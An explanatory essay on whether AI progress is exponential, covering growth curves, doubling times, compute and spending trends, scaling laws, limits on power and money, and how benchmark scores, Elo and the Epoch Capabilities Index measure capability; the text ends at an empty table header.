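# Is AI progress exponential? Growth curves, brain-equivalent computing power and the record of AI forecasts since Turing

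## Growth curves, computing power and forecasts: the basic ideas

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what machines will be able to do and by what date. People have made such forecasts publicly since at least 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about the end of the century computers would often pass for people in a short typed conversation. Most forecasters since then have used one of three methods: extending the growth curve of a quantity such as computer speed, estimating the human brain's computing power and working out when machines will match it, or asking experts for a date. These methods draw on some elementary mathematics of growth and a unit for counting computation.

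### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period:

x(t) = x₀ + at

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and a is the amount added per unit of time. If someone puts ten pounds a month in a tin, their savings grow linearly.

Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each equal period:

x(t) = x₀e^(rt)

The number e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate, the increase per unit of time as a proportion of what is already there. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "fast". A bank balance that earns 1 per cent a year grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, the equation of a straight line with slope r. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the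 axis multiplies the value by the same factor. To test for exponential growth, analysts usually plot the logarithm and look at how well a line fits.

The doubling time T is the time a quantity takes to double. To find it, set x₀e^(rT) equal to 2x₀, cancel x₀ and take logarithms:

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that the "time horizon" of AI systems doubles roughly every seven months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines the time horizon as the human working time of the tasks that a system completes with 50 per cent probability. Seven months is 0.583 of a year, so the growth rate r is 0.693 / 0.583, or about 1.19 per year, and the time horizon grows by a factor of e^1.19, or about 3.3, in a year. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow 8-fold in a year. After five years,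 it would be about 380 times its starting length at the seven-month rate and 32,768 times at the four-month rate, a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude.

Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K:

x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀)e^(−rt))

The mechanism is easier to see in the rate of change, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with the ceiling K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. x increases fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and the curve is shaped like a stretched S, hence the name S-curve. Epidemics are the standard example. *Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (2020) explains the change from exponential to logistic growth by the limited number of people who can still catch the disease.

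Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential:

x(t) = C / (t_c − t)

Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C/(t_c − t), where t is the current date, C is a constant and t_c is a fixed date at which the formula gives infinity. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. With sixteen years to go, the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that four, then two, then one. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before t_c. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development often have in mind a curve whose doubling time shrinks. Such growth is faster than exponential, but it can continue without reaching infinity at any date.

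### Why early data do not show where a curve ends

An exponential and the early part of a logistic curve are hard to tell apart. For example, the three quantities below all start at 1 and at first double, or very nearly double, each period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
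| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 16,120 |

After six doublings, the curve with the low ceiling is 6 per cent below the exponential, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI. At its inflection point, close to period 10, it is half the exponential's value, a gap equal to a tenth of the height of a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,000. The curve with the high ceiling still looks exponential at period 14, and somebody with data from only the first eight periods could not tell whether its ceiling was a million or a billion, or whether it had one at all.

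Epidemiologists met this problem in 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March. The model matched the past well, but its 95 per cent range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially, and it gave a peak only a 26 per cent probability. Cases peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise on artificial data with no errors or gaps, and the range of possible futures was still wide. Even a visible bend in the curve did not show that a peak was coming, because growth in their model can slow down and then continue as a new, slower exponential. Other growth curves pose the same difficulty, though the percentages apply only to that epidemic and that model.

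METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, fitted an exponential to its measurements of time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve has its inflection point in June 2025. They still call continued exponential growth plausible, and argue that nobody can rule out either curve from the data alone. Choosing between them requires later data or an independent reason to expect a limit, such as a shortage of electricity or training text.

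### Computing power, models and tests

Computers store most numbers with fractional parts in a format called floating point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step on such numbers; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the example 3.5 × 7.1. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes them as a stock and a flow, like the water in a tank and the water running through a pipe. Many authors write FLOPs for the amount and FLOPS for the speed, and readers mix them up, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to.

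An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a prediction or a piece of text. A modern model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units. Its developers use a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in response to examples, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this procedure uses. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s completes 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so it would need more than 3,000 years for such a run. A hundred thousand of these chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about twelve days.

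A model uses FLOP during training and again each time someone runs it. Bengio and colleagues attribute large recent gains in mathematics and programming to developers letting models compute for longer before they reply. The performance achieved with a given amount of compute can also change. *Data-Centric AI Governance* describes how, in less than a year, researchers raised the accuracy of image-recognition models on one standard test from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent while cutting the computation required by 42 per cent. Researchers call it a gain in algorithmic efficiency when a fixed level of performance takes less compute than before.

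That standard test was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score models to compare them. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of original mathematics problems that its makers have kept unpublished so that models cannot be trained on them. When it came out in 2024, the leading systems solved under 2 per cent of the problems. Scores of this kind cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a curve of them over time must flatten as models approach the top, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Ge and colleagues note that METR devised its time horizon partly for this reason, because task length has no such limit.

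A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of the term: some writers compare a model with the most advanced ones of its day, others require that it could have dangerous capabilities, and governments often use training compute as a stand-in. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites two such compute thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a United States executive order of 2023. Comparing a model with others of the same date is most useful for studying growth, because dozens of models may reach a fixed threshold a few years after only a few did.

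### Inputs, capability and effects

"AI progress" can mean growth in AI's inputs (chips, money, data and training compute), in its measured capability (benchmark scores or time horizons), or in its effects on the world (for example, on output, jobs or medical care). People switch between these meanings within a single sentence, but the curves need not have the same shape.

Bengio and colleagues describe "scaling laws", which are observed regularities in how models respond to more resources. When developers multiply training compute by ten, performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. If, as a simple example, that amount is always five points on some test and compute grows tenfold every two years, then compute grows exponentially while the score rises linearly, by two and a half points a year. In symbols, if the score is S = a + b ln C and compute is C = C₀e^(rt), then S = a + b ln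 C₀ + brt, which is linear in t. Progress in this example is therefore exponential when measured by compute and steady when measured by test score. The same models might also show exponential growth on a different measure of capability.

The link between capability and real-world effects is looser still. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that scores 90 per cent on a programming benchmark may be unable to build working software. They also mention that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew its model GPT-4.5 although its technical gains had been in line with the scaling laws. Effects can also take years to appear. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics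 and the training of doctors. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* adds that researchers need time to collect data on such effects after they occur. Even if capability has no limit in sight, adoption does, because the share of people or firms that use a technology cannot exceed 100 per cent.

### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend. In 2025 METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Bengio and colleagues put the 50 per cent time horizon at 2.5 hours in 2025. A working month of 160 hours is 64 times that, or six doublings, which would take three and a half years at seven months per doubling, or two years at four months. The difficulty lies in assuming that the doubling will continue and that a month-long task in the test resembles a month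 of somebody's job.

Another method compares computers with the brain. The forecaster estimates brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s judged sufficient to do what the brain does, given the right software. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that brains do not use floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure is a rough translation. To get a date, the forecaster must then add a trend in the speed or price of hardware, so this method also has the uncertainty of trend extension. The software condition is important too, because a sufficiently fast computer does nothing of interest without a suitable program.

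Expert judgement can take account of things that growth curves leave out, such as an unsolved research problem or a likely change in the law. Its weakness is that experts often don't state their reasoning. Their answers also depend on the question, and surveys differ in how they define their central term, human-level AI. It roughly means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but whether the AI must also do the work cheaply, or in every occupation, can shift an answer by many years.

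Other people can score a forecast only if it contains a date, a defined event and a probability. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median forecast was that AI will use 7.4 per cent of United States electricity by the end of 2030. That forecast has a date and a measurable quantity, and the median implies about even odds that the true figure will be higher or lower. METR's forecast has a date but no probability, and "many software tasks" leaves room for argument. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that equals or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and considers all four plausible. The scenarios may help governments plan, but without probabilities, almost nothing that could happen by 2030 would count against them.

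The stated probability matters because confident errors should be penalised more than hesitant ones. A common rule squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave 60 per cent to an event that did not happen scores 0.36, while one who gave it 90 per cent scores 0.81. A single forecast proves little, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. A fair judgement therefore needs a batch of resolved forecasts, meaning those whose date has passed or whose event has happened. A prediction that machines will do something by 2040 can come true at any time before then but cannot fail until 2040, so anyone who scores such predictions early will find only successes.

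## How fast computing power, spending and algorithms grow

How much useful computation goes into an AI model depends on what its developer spends, how many operations a dollar buys, and how well the training method uses them. Researchers multiply these together and call the product effective compute:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the product of spending and chip performance per dollar, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to Epoch's figure of 5-fold yearly growth in training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute required for a given level of performance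 halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of total growth (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 47% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49-fold | 21 months | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 38% |
| Effective compute | 14-fold | 3.1 months | 100% |

The rates cover somewhat different years, so the total is rough. Still, spending clearly contributes about three times as much as better-value chips, and it has the most obvious limit.

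### From transistor counts to cost per computation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. This later version of Moore's law means growth of 41 per cent a year, or 32-fold in a decade.

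Moore was counting components, not measuring speed or price. For decades the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so a chip of the same price did more computing. In the mid-2000s overheating ended the steady rise in clock speeds, and designers turned to many processors working in parallel. AI chips take this further. Much of their circuitry only multiplies grids of numbers, the main operation in a neural network, and they store those numbers in 16 or 8 bits, where traditional scientific computing uses 64. These changes let the cost of AI computation fall faster than transistor counts rise.

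The cost of computation can also be traced back to long before the chip. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared hand calculation with mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and modern computers. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure, with a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts of human-level AI on curves of this kind.

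Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. This measure of performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader Nvidia. A forecast based on the trend up to mid-2024 would therefore have been far too low. The average over a longer period is also 49 per cent a year, since Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well.

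These figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, so they may not hold for companies that rent chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply.

### Training runs and the machines behind them

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 6-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent range). The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Leading companies seldom publish such numbers, and data on their models are sparse after early 2025, so the 5-fold rate describes 2020 to 2025 better than the present. Indirect evidence suggests that growth stayed fast. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end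 of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this equals the computing power of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip released in 2022. That is about 4-fold growth a year, though the figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, including serving customers.

A developer can enlarge a training run with more chips, faster chips or more time. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 machines and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Between 2019 and early 2025, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power demand 2.0-fold. The performance of the largest company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year, measured in each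 machine's fastest number format. The length of training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 4.2-fold a year, which matches the growth in computing used for the largest training runs over roughly the same period.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. A run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

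Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to 2030, projecting a leading machine of 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site already had about 760,000 by late May that year, and in November the dashboard listed the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That trend is based on a handful of sites, whose capacity Epoch infers from satellite images and building permits.

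Growth in the world's supply of AI computing power has slowed. The combined power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 chip surged after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

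### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

The 2.7-fold estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6-fold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the researcher Aaron Scher estimated about 60-fold in a LessWrong post the same year. Over three years, the three rates would multiply efficiency by about 20, 216 and 216,000.

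Part of the gap is because the studies measure progress differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* held prediction error fixed in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The later studies held benchmark performance fixed, so they also captured gains from cleaner data, from training after that stage, and from practice on material that resembles the tests.

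Scher was also measuring how fast followers catch up, meaning how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on a large one's answers, while the company that first reaches a new level has no stronger model to copy. A 60-fold rate of catching up therefore doesn't mean that the frontier moves as if compute were growing 60-fold.

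The value of a better method also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. In small runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. That is less than the gain from Moore's law over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains, and most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

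This makes the simple multiplication at the start of the section less reliable. If many efficiency gains appear only in large runs, they are partly due to spending, and a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Gains from rare inventions are also harder to extrapolate than a smooth curve would make them look, since nobody knows when the next invention like the transformer will come.

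Efficiency gains also show up in prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Dividing out the 1.49-fold gain from chips leaves 3.4- to 6.7-fold, some of which presumably comes from sellers cutting their margins. Epoch AI found yearly price declines from 9-fold to 900-fold, again depending heavily on the test.

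### What more compute buys

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss L fell as a power of compute C:

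L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss requires k^0.05 = 2, which means k = 2^20, or about a million. That is twenty doublings, so the loss always takes twenty times as long to halve as compute takes to double. It halves in nearly nine years if compute doubles every 5.2 months, or in a little over five if effective compute doubles every 3.1 months.

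The 2020 formula treats the entire loss as reducible, but nobody can predict every next word. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) added a constant for the unpredictable part. In its fit, the reducible part falls roughly as C^(−0.15), and about 90 times more compute halves it. That is far less than the million-fold increase in the 2020 formula, but it halves only the reducible part. For the paper's own model, Chinchilla, the fit gives a total loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible, so the 90-fold increase lowers the total by 6 per cent.

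The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the million-fold figure is a sign of very poor returns. In his view, companies use exponentially growing resources to get modest reductions in error, and the regularity of the scaling laws has distracted people from how flat the curves are.

Defenders of scaling reply that a small fall in average error can make a model much more useful. Even weak models can guess most words from grammar and topic. The rest include the rare words that require knowledge or reasoning, such as the result of a long calculation. Getting these right barely lowers the average error, but it gives the user a correct answer. Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 138. Ord's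 arithmetic is correct for prediction error, but no comparable law relates prediction error to usefulness.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024 developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into long chains of reasoning before each answer, both of which the original scaling laws leave out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. The chains of reasoning use inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model.

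Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training, so developers could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total cost. They can do this only a few times. When xAI launched Grok 4, its chart showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. At that share, reinforcement learning compute can hardly grow faster than total training compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts for an early reasoning model that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as longer reasoning at inference does for the same gain. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Charts from one company are thin evidence, and later methods may be more efficient.

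A different drawback of inference is that the developer pays for it again with every answer. But the supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of nominal computing power could therefore handle almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

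### Limits on power, chips and money

If the trends that Pilz and colleagues found continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and the money could be found but expected power to be the main obstacle, because no industrial site had ever needed so much. Companies can avoid this problem by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have.

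So far electricity has not held back the largest sites. They were approaching one gigawatt in late 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate a single site would reach 9 gigawatts by about the middle of 2029, a year ahead of the projection. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so plans for 2028 are already visible, but nobody can yet check plans for 2030 in the same way. Meta, for example, expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

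Chip production also has bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 manufacturers could make enough processors but ran short of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Shortages continued in 2026. Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) that Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted in the quarter to September, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

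The financial strain is already visible in company accounts. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are on track to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, roughly three times the figure for 2024, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four and Oracle was growing by 70 per cent a year and the cash from their operations by 23 per cent, and that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that it had, with $556.9 billion of capital spending in the first nine months of the year against $542.9 billion of operating cash, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011.

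The companies remain profitable and can borrow. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Borrowing can let spending grow faster than income for some years, but not indefinitely.

For a while, the leading AI developers can also increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year, quadrupling supply each year would require spending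 to grow 2.7-fold annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Financial analysts expect spending by the largest data-centre companies to level off after 2027. Their average forecast, charted in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little confidence. If spending did stay flat, the stock of chips would keep growing, but the computing power that companies add each year would rise only as fast as chips improve, by about 1.5-fold a year instead of the recent 2.5-fold.

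## Why the answer depends on how capability is measured

Doubling has a definite meaning for dollars, watts and FLOP, but not for capability, which has no agreed unit. Plotting the same series of models can give a straight line, an S-curve or an exponential, depending on which measure of capability is used.

### Temperature and the three kinds of scale

A cook who sorts pans into cold, warm and hot is using an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Celsius is an interval scale because a rise of ten degrees is the same amount anywhere on it, but its zero is just the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale because its zero is the lowest possible temperature. The psychologist S. S. Stevens coined these terms in the 1940s, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his table, which lists Celsius and Kelvin as examples of interval and ratio scales.

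Suppose a pan of water warms up like this:

| Minute | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 283 |
| 1 | 20 | 68 | 293 |
| 2 | 40 | 104 | 313 |
| 3 | 80 | 176 | 353 |

In Celsius, the water's temperature doubles every minute, which looks like exponential growth. In Fahrenheit it rises by 36 per cent, then 53, then 69, and in kelvins by 3.5 per cent, then 7, then 13. The doubling depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. The acceleration is real, though, because each minute's rise is twice the previous one on all three scales. An interval scale can therefore show whether growth is speeding up, but growth by a constant factor is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

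*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens defined each type of scale by the conversions that leave its information intact. A ratio scale allows multiplying every value by a constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows any function that preserves the order. Multiplying an exponential x₀e^(rt) by a constant leaves its doubling time unchanged, but if a constant is added, the curve no longer grows by a constant factor. Taking logarithms preserves the order but turns the exponential into a straight line, so on an ordinal scale the two shapes are equally correct.

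The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using the typology to design statistical software and thought it ignored decades of work in data analysis. Their objection doesn't affect the arithmetic in the water example, and the argument about AI relies only on that arithmetic.

Gregory Lewis (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that every current measure is at best a ratio scale for something related to capability, such as questions answered or games won, and that nobody knows how to convert that quantity into capability.

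### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, so six out of ten is 50 per cent more than four out of ten. Lewis points out that it would be absurd to conclude that a pupil who scores six is 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who scores four. The two extra questions might be trivial or might take years of study, so as a measure of mathematical ability the score gives little more than a ranking.

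The cap at 100 per cent also bends the curve, as it did on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark's Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the leading models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and the later, corrected set has 43. Still, the score roughly doubled four times in fourteen months, and the cap prevents it from doubling again. Scores on any test that goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved must follow some kind of S-curve.

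People still fit exponentials to scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises four charts that the management professor Ethan Mollick published in early 2026. One fitted an exponential with a doubling time of 237 days to five scores on GDPval, a test that compares AI's work with that of human experts. That curve reached 87 per cent on 5 March and would have passed 100 per cent around 21 April. On another chart, for a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, the eight most recent models all fell below the fitted curve. The essay is right that an S-curve fits these data better, but it goes too far in treating the S-curve as evidence that AI itself is slowing down, because the cap on scores would produce one anyway.

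A percentage score can be converted into odds, which have no upper limit. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 on a correct answer, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. The odds on Tier 4 therefore rose about 770-fold in the same fourteen months. Both descriptions of the scores are accurate, but neither measures how much better the models became at mathematics.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which chess players devised to rank themselves, is based on odds of this kind. If A's rating exceeds B's by d points, A's chance of winning a game without draws is

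P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system used in chess, a player with a 100-point lead has a 64 per cent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. If P is the chance of winning and d is the lead in points, the odds of winning are P/(1 − P) = 10^(d/400), which double with about every 120 points. If a player gains 120 points a year, their rating rises linearly, but their odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same grow exponentially. Some AI leaderboards rate models by the same method, using people's votes for the better of two models' answers instead of game results.

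Odds of winning are a true ratio scale, and in chess they are also close to what people mean by being good at the game. Outside games, odds reflect ability much less closely, because they depend on how finely the contest separates the contestants as well as on how far apart they are. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will almost always hire Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50 per cent will pick Bob nearly as often. Alice's odds differ enormously between the two employers, though her productivity is the same. Similarly, a coding model that beats another a thousand times for each defeat need not be a thousand times better at coding.

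### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They adapted it from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The central equation is

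score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare the two.

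The function σ, called the link, determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. With a logistic link and a slope of 1, going from 50 to 73 per cent, from 73 to 88, or from 88 to 95 each counts as one unit of capability, so 7 percentage points near the top represent as much capability as 23 in the middle. This is a reasonable guess, but still an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a link that is a straight line between 0 and 100 per cent, so that equal gains in score count as equal gains in capability. It fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8 per cent of the variation against 86.4 for the logistic link.

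The equation also does not fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding the same amount to every C and D, or doubling every C and D while halving every α, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention. Its *Methodology* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 2.65 on the original scale, a score of 150. The ECI is thus at most an interval scale, like Celsius, so a model that scores 160 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 80.

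On this scale progress looks steady. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The method uses no information about release dates or training compute, so it does not force the scores to rise steadily over time. The trend also does not depend much on which tests are included. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the yearly rise on their original scale stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of cases, with a central estimate of 0.55.

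The table below follows an imaginary series of models that gains exactly 15 ECI points a year. The expected scores are calculated from the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for each of two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). The last column uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *FAQ* that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

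| Year | ECI | WeirdML score | ARC-AGI score | Time horizon, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
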